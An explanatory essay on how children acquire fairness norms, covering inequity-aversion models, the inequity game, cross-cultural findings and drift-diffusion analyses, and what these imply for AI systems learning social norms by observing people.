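# How children learn fairness norms, and what this means for teaching social norms to AI by observation

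## What a social norm is and what a learner can observe of it

Children learn how to share largely by living among people who already share in a certain way. They watch, other people correct them, and before long they correct others. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system could learn the values and norms of the community it works in as a child does, by observation, so its makers would not have to try to write one moral code for everybody.

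Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, says in the University of Washington's announcement of the study (2025) that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught.'" How much of a norm a learner can learn by watching people depends on how much of it is visible in their behavior, and on one influential account, much of it is not.

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's (2006) account. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough people know the rule and the kind of situation it covers, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it too (a normative expectation).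 Some people also need to believe that others may sanction them. A sanction is any visible response that marks behaviour as wrong, from a protest to a fine. Other people comply without that prospect because they find the expectation reasonable.

The preference is conditional, and this explains most of what is distinctive about norms. Someone who stops believing that others comply or care no longer wants to comply. A norm can therefore exist in a group where nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they thought the rest did.

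Anna has a bag of six sweets and gives three to Ben. She may do this out of habit, having always divided sweets equally at home without thinking about it. Or she may have a personal preference for equal shares, which she would defend if asked. In either case, learning that every other child in the class keeps the whole bag would not change what she does, because her reasons never included how other children behave.

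A convention differs in that people follow it out of self-interest once they expect others to, so nobody has to disapprove of those who break it. Suppose the teacher holds the bag, asks each child to name a number, and gives each child that many sweets only if the two numbers add up to six or less. If Anna expects Ben to say three, she does best to say three herself, because four would leave them both with nothing and two would waste a sweet. A convention of four for the older child and two for the younger would work as well.

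In the fourth story, Anna has the bag and wants more than three sweets. She hands over half because she believes that children in this class split evenly and that they think she should. If she learned that the others keep their sweets, or that none of them would mind, she would keep more. This is the only story in which she is following a social norm, yet all four end with three sweets each. The stories differ in how Anna would act if her beliefs about the other children changed, and an observer may wait a long time to see that happen.

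The test can be quite contrived even in a laboratory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting while the other cooperates. A player may cooperate to follow a norm or out of goodwill toward the other player, and ordinary play does not easily show which motive the player has. Bicchieri suggests announcing that the other player will move second and must do the opposite, so the first player can only cheat or be cheated. A benevolent player would still cooperate if the loss were small, but one who cooperates only because of the norm would see no reason to.

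### What people do and what they approve of

Even if a learner only wants to know what the rule is, and not why any one person follows it, there are two answers. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The terms come from social psychology, where *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed how far the two can differ. The researchers put a large handbill on the windscreens of cars in a hospital car park and watched from hiding to see which of 139 returning visitors threw it on the ground. Disapproval of littering is strong and widespread, and presumably did not change from day to day during the study. Yet 41% of visitors littered when the researchers had scattered litter on the floor beforehand, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it.

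The researchers also varied whether visitors saw someone else litter. When an accomplice dropped a handbill in front of them, 54% of visitors littered on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one. When the accomplice only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Seeing one person litter on a clean floor therefore seemed to make others litter less, whereas copying would have made them litter more. But the drop from 14% to 6% was too small to be statistically reliable, and the effect of the surroundings is the safer finding. FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms* describes a replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) in which the surroundings again made a difference, but a single piece of litter could be enough to lead people to drop more.

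Young children's sharing also differs from the rule they recognise. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues' review of the experiments, *The Developmental Foundations of Human Fairness*, reports that three-year-olds recognise equal shares as the rule but keep more for themselves. A learner who saw only how three-year-olds share would conclude that the rule was to keep the larger share.

### What a newcomer has to go on

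*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) sorts normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary. A newcomer to a group, whether a child, an immigrant or a machine, has three corresponding kinds of evidence: how people behave, how they react to one another's behaviour, and what they say about how to behave, including explicit instruction.

Behaviour is the most plentiful of these and the most ambiguous. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) gives the example of a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward, acting in line with the rules of chess without following them. Prohibitions are harder still to infer from behaviour, because there is nothing to see when people obey them. Bicchieri mentions the rules against staring at passers-by and touching people one is not close to, which foreigners tend to learn by breaking them.

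A norm sometimes leads people to do the opposite of what it prescribes. In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with whom they would have to share the catch. They mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would later have to repay. The norm of sharing explains this secrecy, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

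Reactions come closer to the "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists reactions ranging from correction and a disapproving posture to open criticism, gossip, ostracism and violence. When a child with no stake in the matter corrects somebody, Schmidt and Rakoczy take this as the clearest sign that the child grasps the force of a norm. They add that a child's silence proves little, since the child may just be shy. For anyone who learns from reactions, silence is likewise poor evidence that no rule exists, because people leave some norms unenforced and many norms go unbroken for long stretches. A rebuke is good evidence of a rule, but some reactions are only surprise. In another of Bicchieri's examples, someone who walks through a Pittsburgh winter without a coat puzzles the neighbours but breaks no norm.

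One sentence of instruction can convey a prohibition that a newcomer might otherwise take months to discover. But hardly anyone could state how much eye contact is proper with a superior, as Heyes points out. People also endorse rules that they break in private. In the terms of the definition above, a newcomer forms empirical expectations from behaviour, and normative expectations from reactions and instruction. None of the three sources shows directly whether people's willingness to comply is conditional.

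### Why fairness is a good test case

Researchers who study how norms are learned often focus on fairness, in the narrow sense of how people divide things. They can measure it in small games played for sweets or coins, using the equal split as a fixed comparison. A person who follows the rule also gives something up, so following it is harder to mistake for convenience. Groups also differ over what is fair. In some traditional societies, people divide goods by rank, and everyone involved accepts the result as just. Without such variation, nobody could tell whether a learner had picked up the local rule or arrived with it. McAuliffe and colleagues acknowledge that defining fairness as giving something up in response to unequal shares leaves out merit, need and fair procedure.

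Two games recur throughout this research. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split and the second accepts it or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. (In a variant for children, the inequity game, the experimenter fixes the split and one child accepts or rejects it.)

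*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) brings together ultimatum game experiments from several countries. The great majority of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none offered less than 20%, and responders often rejected low offers. If both players were selfish, the responder would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer would offer next to nothing. Comparing offers in the ultimatum and dictator games helps to separate generosity from caution, because proposers risk refusal only in the ultimatum game. Children of about six to eight offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, while the few studies of younger children find no such difference.

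Fehr and Schmidt also supplied the formula that much of the later work uses. It gives the utility U, the value that a person places on an outcome, when that person receives x and the other player receives y:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

"Max" takes the larger of the two quantities in brackets, so each penalty applies only when the gap runs in its direction. The envy parameter α is the weight a person puts on being behind, and the guilt parameter β is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. They rule out β = 1 because a person would then throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead, which they find implausible. They exclude negative values for simplicity, although they believe that some people enjoy being ahead.

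Suppose a proposer offers 2 coins out of 10. For a responder with α = 0.5, the offer is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting it is worth 0, so this responder rejects, while a responder with α below one third would accept. A dictator who keeps 8 coins and has β = 0.5 gets 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, the same as from an even split. Each coin given away costs the dictator one coin and narrows the gap by two, so a dictator with β above 0.5 gives until the shares are equal, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. Real behaviour is less clear-cut, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that for a fair number of people the dislike of being ahead does not grow linearly.

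The formula is good for measurement, but it does not describe a norm, because nothing in it depends on what a person believes others do or expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes this objection with the example of someone who keeps a shared bathroom clean only if the flatmates do the same, which aversion to inequity cannot explain. The formula also assumes that people compare their share to an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt justify this on the ground that people arrive in the laboratory as equals, and they leave the right point of comparison in other settings to be determined by evidence. In a society that divides goods by rank, it would presumably be different.

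### Ways for a machine to learn

Machine-learning researchers describe an agent by its policy, a rule that says what it does in each situation. They often add a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. In reinforcement learning, the agent searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total under a given reward function. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from observed behaviour the reward function that would explain it. In an example from the University of Washington, reinforcement learning rewards a tennis-playing robot for scoring points, whereas with IRL the robot watches professionals and infers that they are trying to score points.

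Oliveira and colleagues chose IRL for their own study, which trained agents on how people shared in a cooking game, because a reward function can carry over to situations that the demonstrators never faced. An imitation learner that had only seen Anna share a bag of six sweets might learn to hand over three, and would have little basis for dividing a bag of ten. An IRL learner that used the Fehr–Schmidt formula to model her choice would infer that her β was at least one half, and would split the ten evenly as well. But if Anna shares only because her class expects it, the same β would wrongly predict that she would share at a school where nobody else does.

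## Receiving less and receiving more: two aversions that develop separately

Disadvantageous inequity aversion means giving something up to avoid receiving less than another person, and advantageous inequity aversion means giving something up to avoid receiving more. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) describe an influential view that the sense of fairness consists of these two aversions, which develop separately. They appear several years apart in North American children, the group researchers have tested most, though they can look like a single dislike of inequality in adults who show both.

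### The inequity game

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, introduced a game that measures both aversions with the same apparatus. They set up a table in public parks in and around Boston and recruited 178 pairs of children, aged about four to eight, who did not know each other. The two children sat face to face across a device with a tray on each side. An adult put sweets on both trays, and only one child, the decider, chose what happened to them. Pulling a green handle tipped the trays outwards, and each child's sweets fell into that child's bowl. Pulling a red handle tipped the trays inwards, and all the sweets fell into a covered bowl in the middle, leaving both children with nothing.

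Each decider faced twelve splits. Six were equal, with one sweet each (1–1). For 86 of the deciders, the other six splits gave them one sweet and their partner four (1–4). For the remaining 92, those six gave the decider four and the partner one (4–1). The deciders had three practice trials (1–1, 0–1 and 1–0) before these twelve, and the adult announced the outcome of every decision. The children took home the sweets that ended up in their bowls.

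In an ultimatum game, a responder who turns down a low offer may be punishing the proposer for making it. Here the adult, rather than the child's partner, made the splits to rule out that motive.

The equal trials serve as a baseline because children sometimes pull the red handle for reasons unconnected with fairness. In pilot sessions, some turned sweets down because they disliked the colour, so Blake and McAuliffe drew the sweets blindly from a bag so that unpopular colours would turn up about as often in equal trials as in unequal ones. A child who refuses four of the six 1–4 splits and four of the six 1–1 splits has shown no aversion to inequity, because only refusing unequal splits more often than equal ones counts as evidence of it.

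### What a refusal implies

The Fehr–Schmidt formula puts a price on each refusal. As in the ultimatum game, refusing is worth 0, so a decider who behaves as the formula describes refuses any split worth less than that. An equal split is worth 1 and nobody should refuse it. The unequal splits come out as follows:

1–4: U = 1 − 3α, which is below zero if α > 1/3

4–1: U = 4 − 3β, which is below zero if β > 4/3

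An α above one third is not unusual. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, and they think some people's behaviour in bargaining games implies values as high as 4. But they keep β below 1, and refusing 4–1 requires a higher value, because the child gives up four sweets to close a gap of three. The standard model therefore predicts that nobody of any age refuses 4–1. If a machine fitted the model to a child who did refuse, and kept β within its usual limits, it would have to treat the refusals as errors.

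Some children do refuse such splits. Blake and McAuliffe mention an earlier ultimatum game among nine-year-olds at a summer camp, in which 23% of responders turned down an offer of 8 for themselves and 2 for the proposer. The threshold is the same, since 8 − 6β falls below zero when β exceeds 4/3. (These responders may have felt for the proposers, who had only two offers to choose from.)

A β high enough to explain refusing 4–1 should also make the same children very generous in other choices. Choosing 1–1 over 2–0 requires a β of only one half. In another study that Blake and McAuliffe cite, eight-year-olds made that choice about half the time when the recipient was in their own class, and 12% of the time when the recipient was in a different class. If β were a fixed trait and these children were typical, few eight-year-olds would refuse 4–1 with a stranger. It seems more likely that refusing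 gives a child some benefit that the formula leaves out, such as having kept to a rule or looking fair to the partner. For a child with a β of one half, 4–1 is worth 2.5 sweets, so this benefit would have to be worth more than that.

Accepting 4–1, on the other hand, reveals little, because a child with a β of 1 would accept it and so would a child who did not care at all about being ahead. The decider cannot pass a sweet across, because the game's designers wanted to separate sympathy for the partner from dislike of the inequity. Ulber and Tomasello (2016) object that this restriction introduces its own confound. A child may dislike being ahead and still think it silly to leave two people with nothing.

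### The ages at which each aversion appears

Blake and McAuliffe counted the children who refused unequal splits more often than equal ones.

| Age | Refused 1–4 more often than 1–1 | Refused 4–1 more often than 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |
| 5 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| 6 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| 7 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 8 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

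At every age, children refused 1–4 splits more often on average than 1–1 splits, and the difference grew with age. Only the eight-year-olds showed a reliable difference between 4–1 and 1–1. Several of them refused all six 4–1 splits, giving up 24 sweets each, and about half gave up at least 16.

Summaries of this research usually put the onset of aversion to disadvantage at about four and aversion to advantage at about eight. These are the ages at which a group's average first clearly differs from the baseline. The share of children who refused 4–1 rises more gradually, from none at four to two in five at seven, and that condition included only thirteen eight-year-olds. Later work still found similar ages in Boston, and a slightly earlier age for aversion to advantage in rural Canada.

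Decision times also differed between the two conditions. Children of all ages took longer over 1–4 than over 1–1, whether they accepted or refused. Four- to seven-year-olds decided as quickly on 4–1 as on 1–1, though their few refusals took about 2.7 seconds, compared with 2.0 for acceptances. Eight-year-olds hesitated over 4–1 even when they accepted it.

### Why young children refuse to have less

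A child who refuses a 1–4 split might be complaining to the adult who sets the splits, in the hope of getting a better one. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 124 pairs aged four to nine. The experimenter chose the split in half the trials, and a shuffled card determined it in the other half. If children were complaining, they should have refused more often when the experimenter chose. For both 1–4 and 4–1, they refused at the same rate whether the experimenter or the card determined the split.

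In a second experiment by the same team, another 201 children played alone, knowing that any sweets on the far tray would go back into the bag. Under the formula, a lone child should accept 1–4, because it is worth one sweet and there is nobody to fall behind. Yet children in every age group still refused 1–4 more often than 1–1. One sweet apparently looks like a poor deal beside four, even when nobody gets the four. Refusals were more frequent with a partner present, so the comparison with another child does matter. But an α calculated from refusals in the ordinary game would overstate envy, because it would include this disappointment at seeing four sweets and getting one.

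*Children reject inequity out of spite* (McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken, 2014) considers two explanations for why a partner's presence matters: frustration at getting the smaller amount, and spite, meaning a wish to deprive the other child of the larger one. The Yale Daily News describes the two situations. In one, refusing a single sweet also deprived the partner of four. In the other, the partner had already received four, and the decider could only take one sweet or go without. A frustrated child might refuse in both situations, while a spiteful child would refuse only when it deprived the partner. Four- to nine-year-olds were more likely to refuse when doing so deprived the partner, but adults were not.

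The word "spite" may suggest more malice than the experiment can establish, because the formula predicts the same pattern for anyone who simply dislikes being behind. When the partner keeps four sweets regardless, taking one is worth 1 − 3α and refusing it is worth −4α, so taking it is always better. In the ordinary game, refusing 1–4 both takes sweets from the partner and makes the two children equal, and a child could refuse for either reason.

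Choices between two fixed options separate the motives better. In one experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues describe in their review, five- and six-year-olds chose between two sweets for each child and one for themselves with none for the other child. They were willing to take the smaller amount to come out ahead. In the formula, that choice requires a β below −1, far outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt allow. So at least some young children who refuse to have less than their partner also want to have more, even if that leaves them with fewer sweets. Their refusals of 1–4 are therefore poor evidence that they care about equality.

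### Knowing the rule and keeping the stickers

Young children know they are supposed to share equally. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, asked three- to eight-year-olds how they should share, how others should share, and how they thought another child had shared with them. Children of all ages answered that everyone should share equally, and predicted that the other child had done so. But when they had to share, only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so equally. One of the researchers wrote in Time that the children were dividing stickers and that the younger ones tended to keep most or all of them.

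In Bicchieri's terms, these younger children had the empirical and normative expectations that go with a norm, but lacked the preference to comply.

Two findings count against the explanation that children mean to share but lack the self-control to resist the stickers. First, Smith and colleagues asked children to predict what they themselves would do. A child whose willpower fails at the last moment should predict a fair split and then not make it, but the three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. The second finding comes from the practice trials in Boston. If four sweets were too tempting to refuse, a single sweet in a 1–0 split should have been easier to refuse, especially for children who readily gave up a single sweet to avoid 1–4. But four-, five- and six-year-olds accepted 1–0 as often as 1–1. Seven-year-olds refused it more often, though as a group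 they did not refuse 4–1. The formula would produce this pattern for a β between 1 and 4/3.

McAuliffe and colleagues still give self-control a large role in their review, citing evidence that children with better behavioural control follow the sharing rule more closely, at least up to age twelve. In another study, six-year-olds said they would reject an unfair offer but then accepted real ones. Both findings fit the idea that self-control helps children act on a rule they already want to follow. They do not explain why six-year-olds expect to keep the stickers and openly say so.

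Hurried children were more likely to refuse to receive more than a partner, the opposite of what we would expect if fairness depended on holding back a selfish impulse. Corbit (2024), in *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity*, ran the game on a tablet with 158 pairs of four- to ten-year-olds from a rural community in Canada. Some deciders had to answer as fast as they could, and others had to wait ten seconds and think. In both groups, children began to refuse 4–1 more often than 1–1 at around six. After that, refusals of 4–1 rose more steeply with age among the hurried children, and the difference between the groups was clearest at six and seven. Time pressure made no difference to refusals of 1–4, which began at about five, increased until about eight and then declined slightly.

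The effect was modest (p = 0.03) and comes from a single community, so it needs to be replicated. It is also hard to reconcile with the Boston eight-year-olds, who slowed down when they faced 4–1. Corbit suggests that when children choose their own pace, a slow answer reflects conflict between two options and is weak evidence of which one comes more readily. Taken at face value, the Canadian result means that by middle childhood refusing an advantage is closer to a habit than to an act of self-restraint, and that ten seconds of thought gives a child time to find reasons for keeping the sweets.

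The gap between the fairness rule and what children do can also last well beyond age eight. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared 34 nine- and ten-year-olds from a primary school in Chengdu with 31 university students in Guangzhou. Participants divided tokens in a version of the dictator game, sometimes between themselves and an anonymous recipient and sometimes between two other people. A token could be worth more to one side than to the other, so splitting the tokens equally did not always split the money equally. For example, when a token was worth one cent to the person dividing and three to the recipient, the fair way to split four tokens was to keep three and give one.

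Xu and colleagues then fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula in which both weights could be negative. When participants divided money between two other people, children and adults alike disliked inequality in either direction, and the children were fairer than the adults. When their own money was at stake, the children were more selfish. The adults disliked having more than the other person, whereas the children's choices implied that they enjoyed it. These children were older than the Boston eight-year-olds who gave up 24 sweets. The samples are small and come from another country, where children may learn different rules. The set-up also differed, because in Boston the person who would have got less was sitting across the table.

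### Who can see

Parents and other onlookers watched the Boston games, and Blake and McAuliffe acknowledged that eight-year-olds might refuse 4–1 to look fair. They thought reputation was a less likely reason for refusing 1–4, since a child who wanted to impress a parent would do better to let the partner have the four sweets.

*Costly fairness in children is influenced by who is watching* tested the idea with 4–1 splits. In an experiment with 212 pairs aged six to nine, some children played in public as before, some played with a recipient who was unaware of the splits, and some decided in private. The statistical model estimated the odds of refusal, which are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of accepting. For a child of average age in the public game, the odds of refusing 4–1 were about fourteen times the odds of refusing 1–1. This ratio was about four when the recipient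 was unaware of the splits and a little under three in private. In a further experiment with 134 pairs of eight- and nine-year-olds, an audience of peers did not restore refusals to the level of the public game, so the recipient's knowledge seems to matter more than being watched in general.

Much of children's aversion to receiving more therefore comes from knowing that the other child can see what is happening. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012), in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, likewise argue that part of the change with age is a growing concern to appear fair. This is a weaker explanation for the refusals that remain when the recipient is unaware, though those children may still have wanted to appear fair to the experimenter.

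Reputation does not easily explain the timing either. Blake and McAuliffe assumed that children start to care about it between six and eight, which would fit the age at which they start to refuse 4–1. But *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012) found that five-year-olds, choosing whether to give one or four stickers to a child they knew, were more generous when others were aware of their choice. If five-year-olds already care how they look and still accept 4–1 in front of everyone, they may not yet think that accepting it looks bad. The change by eight would then be in their idea of what other people expect.

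### A feeling or a rule

Although β is called the guilt parameter, there is little sign that guilt leads children to refuse. In an exploratory analysis, *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* compared how children said they felt about a 4–1 split with whether they then refused it. Children who reported feeling worse about leaving a peer at a disadvantage were no more likely to refuse. This result is preliminary, and children may be bad at reporting such feelings, but if guilt caused the refusals, one would expect some connection.

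The Boston eight-year-olds tended to explain their decisions by citing a rule. One said, "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair." Blake and McAuliffe noted such remarks informally, and conclude that children of this age at least know of a general norm that applies to themselves as well as to others. But children can cite a rule that didn't affect their decision, so we can't tell from these remarks whether they had accepted the norm as their own.

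Better evidence comes from cases where the same payoffs have different meanings. *The Development of Inequity Aversion* reports three studies with 501 children in which seven- and eight-year-olds were more willing than four- to six-year-olds to create an unequal split that left themselves with less. In the inequity game, children of the same age almost always refuse 1–4. A single α cannot describe both results, because it depends only on how much each child gets. If older children are judging whether a split is unfair, that would explain why they are more willing to take less when it is their own generous choice than when someone else decides.

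A partner's circumstances can also change which unequal offers children accept. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, had 111 children aged 10 to 12 in Sichuan respond to offers to split ten coins in an ultimatum game. Some read that their partners were students living in extreme poverty and saw pictures of such students' daily lives, while the others read about a day at an urban school. The children who believed that their partners were poor were more likely to accept offers that gave them less than their partners, and to reject offers that gave them more. They also gave more in a dictator game afterwards.

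Wang takes this as a sign that altruism comes before fairness when the two conflict. Accepting a low offer and giving more in the dictator game fit that reading, but the rejections do not. Turning down 8–2 takes two coins away from a child in poverty, so somebody who wanted only to help would accept it. The children who rejected offers seem more likely to have thought it wrong to take most of the coins from a person who has so little. They may also have guessed what the study was about, since they answered questions about their sympathy before they played.

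The aversion to receiving more varies between societies. Blake has concluded from this that children learn it in particular social environments, and that the aversion to receiving less is not as open to such influence. He adds that nobody yet knows what in those environments produces the aversion to receiving more.

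## How fairness differs between children in different societies

Most of the ages given so far come from children in North America. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested whether children elsewhere develop the same two aversions, using the inequity game with 866 pairs aged 4 to 15 in seven countries. About half of the deciders faced 1–4 splits and the rest faced 4–1 splits. Both groups also faced equal splits.

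| Country | Community | Main livelihoods | Pairs | Aversion to receiving more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Antigonish, a small university town | Professions, trade, farming | 96 | Yes |
| India | Villages in Andhra Pradesh | Farm labour | 104 | No |
| Mexico | A Maya village in Yucatán | Subsistence farming | 68 | No |
| Peru | Villages around San Pedro de Saño | Farming, crafts, labour | 149 | No |
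| Senegal | Dakar, a city of three million | Trade, services, fishing | 128 | No |
| Uganda | Villages near Fort Portal | Subsistence farming | 114 | Yes |
| USA | Boston | Professions, trade, labour | 207 | Yes |

Children in all seven countries were averse to receiving less than another child. This aversion was present by the ages of four to six in the USA and Canada, but only by about ten in Mexico, and it grew stronger with age everywhere except Mexico. Children were also averse to receiving more in only three countries, the USA, Canada and Uganda, and this appeared several years later. Blake and colleagues had predicted it for the USA and Canada, because Western adults are more willing than most to keep shares equal even when they end up with less themselves, but they had not predicted it for Uganda.

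The treats differed from place to place, but that is unlikely to explain the pattern. Children responded the same way to treats they valued more and treats they valued less, and the treats within each community were the same for both kinds of split.

A "no" in the table means that a community's children did not refuse 4–1 reliably more often than 1–1. Some of them may still have minded having more, as some of the seven-year-olds in the earlier Boston study did. The groups were also small. Only about 48 Canadian deciders faced 4–1 splits, spread over at least three age groups. The researchers tested no adults, and in most communities they tested no children over twelve, so people in Dakar or Andhra Pradesh may well start refusing an advantage as teenagers or later.

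### Different preferences or different ways of deciding

A child may accept a 4–1 split because they are glad to have more, or they may pull the green handle out of habit or haste. Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*. They timed the decisions of 807 of the same children from video recordings and fitted a drift-diffusion model, which accounts for both what people choose and how long they take.

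The model represents a decision as a point moving between two boundaries, one for accepting and one for refusing. The point drifts towards the option the child prefers, with some random variation, and the child acts when it reaches a boundary. The model has four parameters. The drift rate (v) is the direction and strength of the preference, positive for accepting and negative for refusing. The threshold (a) is the distance between the boundaries, which is larger for a more cautious child. The starting point (z) is off-centre if the child leans towards one handle before considering the split. Non-decision time (t) covers looking at the trays and moving the hand.

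If the point starts in the middle and the jitter has a standard size, the probability of accepting is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·a))

A child with v = 0.5 and a = 2 accepts 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds on average, not counting t. A more cautious child with the same preference and a = 3 accepts 82% of the time and takes 1.9 seconds. A child with a stronger preference, v = 0.75, and a = 2 also accepts 82% of the time, but takes only 0.8 seconds. Because the last two children accept equally often, an observer needs their decision times to tell that one likes the split more and the other is more cautious.

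In the best-fitting version of the model, the drift rate varied with the country, the child's age and the kind of split. The threshold also varied by country, and was lowest in the USA, where children favoured speed, and highest in Senegal and Canada. But it didn't change with age or the kind of split, so it cannot explain why older children in some countries refused 4–1 in particular. The starting point was central everywhere, and non-decision time did not differ between countries. The children in these communities therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they value the splits.

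To measure each aversion, Amir and colleagues subtracted the drift rate for equal splits from the drift rate for unequal ones, so a negative result means that children preferred the equal split. They counted a difference as credible if the range of its 90% most plausible values excluded zero. For 1–4 splits, ten- to twelve-year-olds credibly preferred equality in all six countries with data (no Mexican children of that age faced this split), and the countries did not differ. For 4–1 splits, four- to six-year-olds did not prefer equality in any country. Ugandan children did at seven to nine, and American and Canadian children did at ten to twelve.

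These ages are uncertain. Earlier studies found that aversion to receiving more appears at about eight in Boston and about six in rural Canada. The Ugandan preference was no longer credible among ten- to twelve-year-olds. In Mexico, the model found that children aged four to six preferred equality to a 1–4 split, whereas the refusals had suggested that this preference appears at about ten. Only 49 Mexican children had usable recordings, so it is doubtful whether Mexico is an exception.

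Finding an effect in one country but not in another also does not guarantee that the two countries differ. At ages ten to twelve, American and Canadian children were credibly more averse to having more than others than children in Peru and Senegal were, but Amir and colleagues report no such difference between the American and Canadian children and those in India.

They also discarded every decision that took longer than 2.5 seconds. In the earlier Boston study, younger children rarely refused 4–1, and when they did, they took longer than that on average. If children in this sample were similar, the cut-off would have removed many of the decisions in which a young child gave up four sweets after hesitating.

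The drift rate also does not show why a child prefers a split. When asked to explain their refusals, some children said that both should have the same amount, and others said that they did not want the partner to get more. How often children gave each reason varied between societies. Because the partner always sat opposite the child, the drift rate would also include any value the child placed on looking fair.

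### What might explain the variation

Blake and colleagues suggest several reasons why children in some places come to refuse an advantage. They did not measure any of these in the seven communities, so the evidence for these reasons comes from other research or from how well they fit the data in the table.

Trade among strangers is the best-supported explanation for why fairness differs between adults in different societies, but it fits these children poorly. Adults in societies with more market exchange tend to give more in the dictator game and offer more in the ultimatum game, so their children may see equal sharing more consistently. Yet children in Dakar, where the economy depends on trade and services, did not refuse an advantage, while children in Uganda did, in villages of about 500 people where most families grow much of their own food.

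Another possibility is that Western parents encourage independence, which leads children to worry earlier about their standing among peers. This would fit the finding that American children refuse a 4–1 split much less often when the partner cannot see what is happening. If reputation were the whole explanation, a private version of the game should remove most of the difference between Boston and Dakar. But the evidence about parents comes from separate research, and the explanation may not apply to Uganda.

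Blake and colleagues point out that the Ugandan schools they recruited from had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on Western ideas of fairness. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and acknowledge that the children may have had other reasons. They propose testing children in Ugandan communities with similar norms but different schools. If those children also refused an advantage, contact with Western teachers would be an unlikely cause.

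Familiarity between the paired children is the only one of these explanations that anyone has tested on the data. Many of the Mexican pairs already knew each other, and children may be less envious of a friend. When Amir and colleagues replaced country in their model with whether the two children were friends or acquaintances, the model fitted considerably worse, so familiarity alone cannot account for the differences between countries, though it could contribute to them. Blake and colleagues also suggest that children in the Maya village may compete less with one another, which would delay an aversion that serves to protect their status.

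Seven communities are too few to establish why three of them show the pattern and the others don't. There are 35 ways to pick three communities out of seven, so a trait unrelated to fairness that is present in exactly three of them has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the pattern. Someone who tried ten such traits would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one match. Each country is also represented by a single community or group of neighbouring villages, so "Uganda" here means some villages near Fort Portal.

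Comparing communities within one society avoids some of these problems. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* reports a game with 179 children aged 3 to 18 in camps of the Agta, a people in the Philippines. Each child had five sweets and chose whether to keep each one or give it to somebody. Children's generosity varied substantially between camps, and the only strong predictor of it was the average generosity of the adults in the camp, not the generosity of the child's own parents. This suggests that children pick up the habits of a whole community, although something else about a camp, such as how much food it had, could have made both adults and children more generous.

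### Whether an aversion found everywhere is innate

Aversion to receiving less appeared in every community, which may suggest that people are born with it. *Children across societies punish unfairness* argues more cautiously that if a behaviour appears fairly early in children from diverse cultures, that is some evidence that it is "a core part of being human."

But a behaviour can be universal because everyone learns it, as people everywhere learn to cook. Children everywhere have to share with siblings or playmates, and they may all learn that those who accept less keep getting less. Blake and colleagues think that refusing a smaller share than someone else's benefits children in the long run, whatever the local norms are. That could explain why evolution favoured refusing, but it could equally explain why children in seven countries learned to do it. The late start in Mexico, if real,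 would also be odd for a behaviour that develops without learning.

Some of the refusals may also have little to do with fairness. American children sometimes refused a 1–4 allocation even when they played alone. The seven-country study had no such condition, so it could not measure how much of the refusal it found in every country came from disappointment alone.

The same ambiguity appears in research on animals, which Blake and colleagues cited as a sign that the aversion might have deep evolutionary roots. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for pieces of cucumber. When a neighbour got a grape for the same token, some refused to take part or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Refusing the cucumber leaves a monkey even further behind its neighbour, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula would not predict it. The monkey could be protesting unequal treatment, or it may just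 have lost interest in cucumber after seeing a grape.

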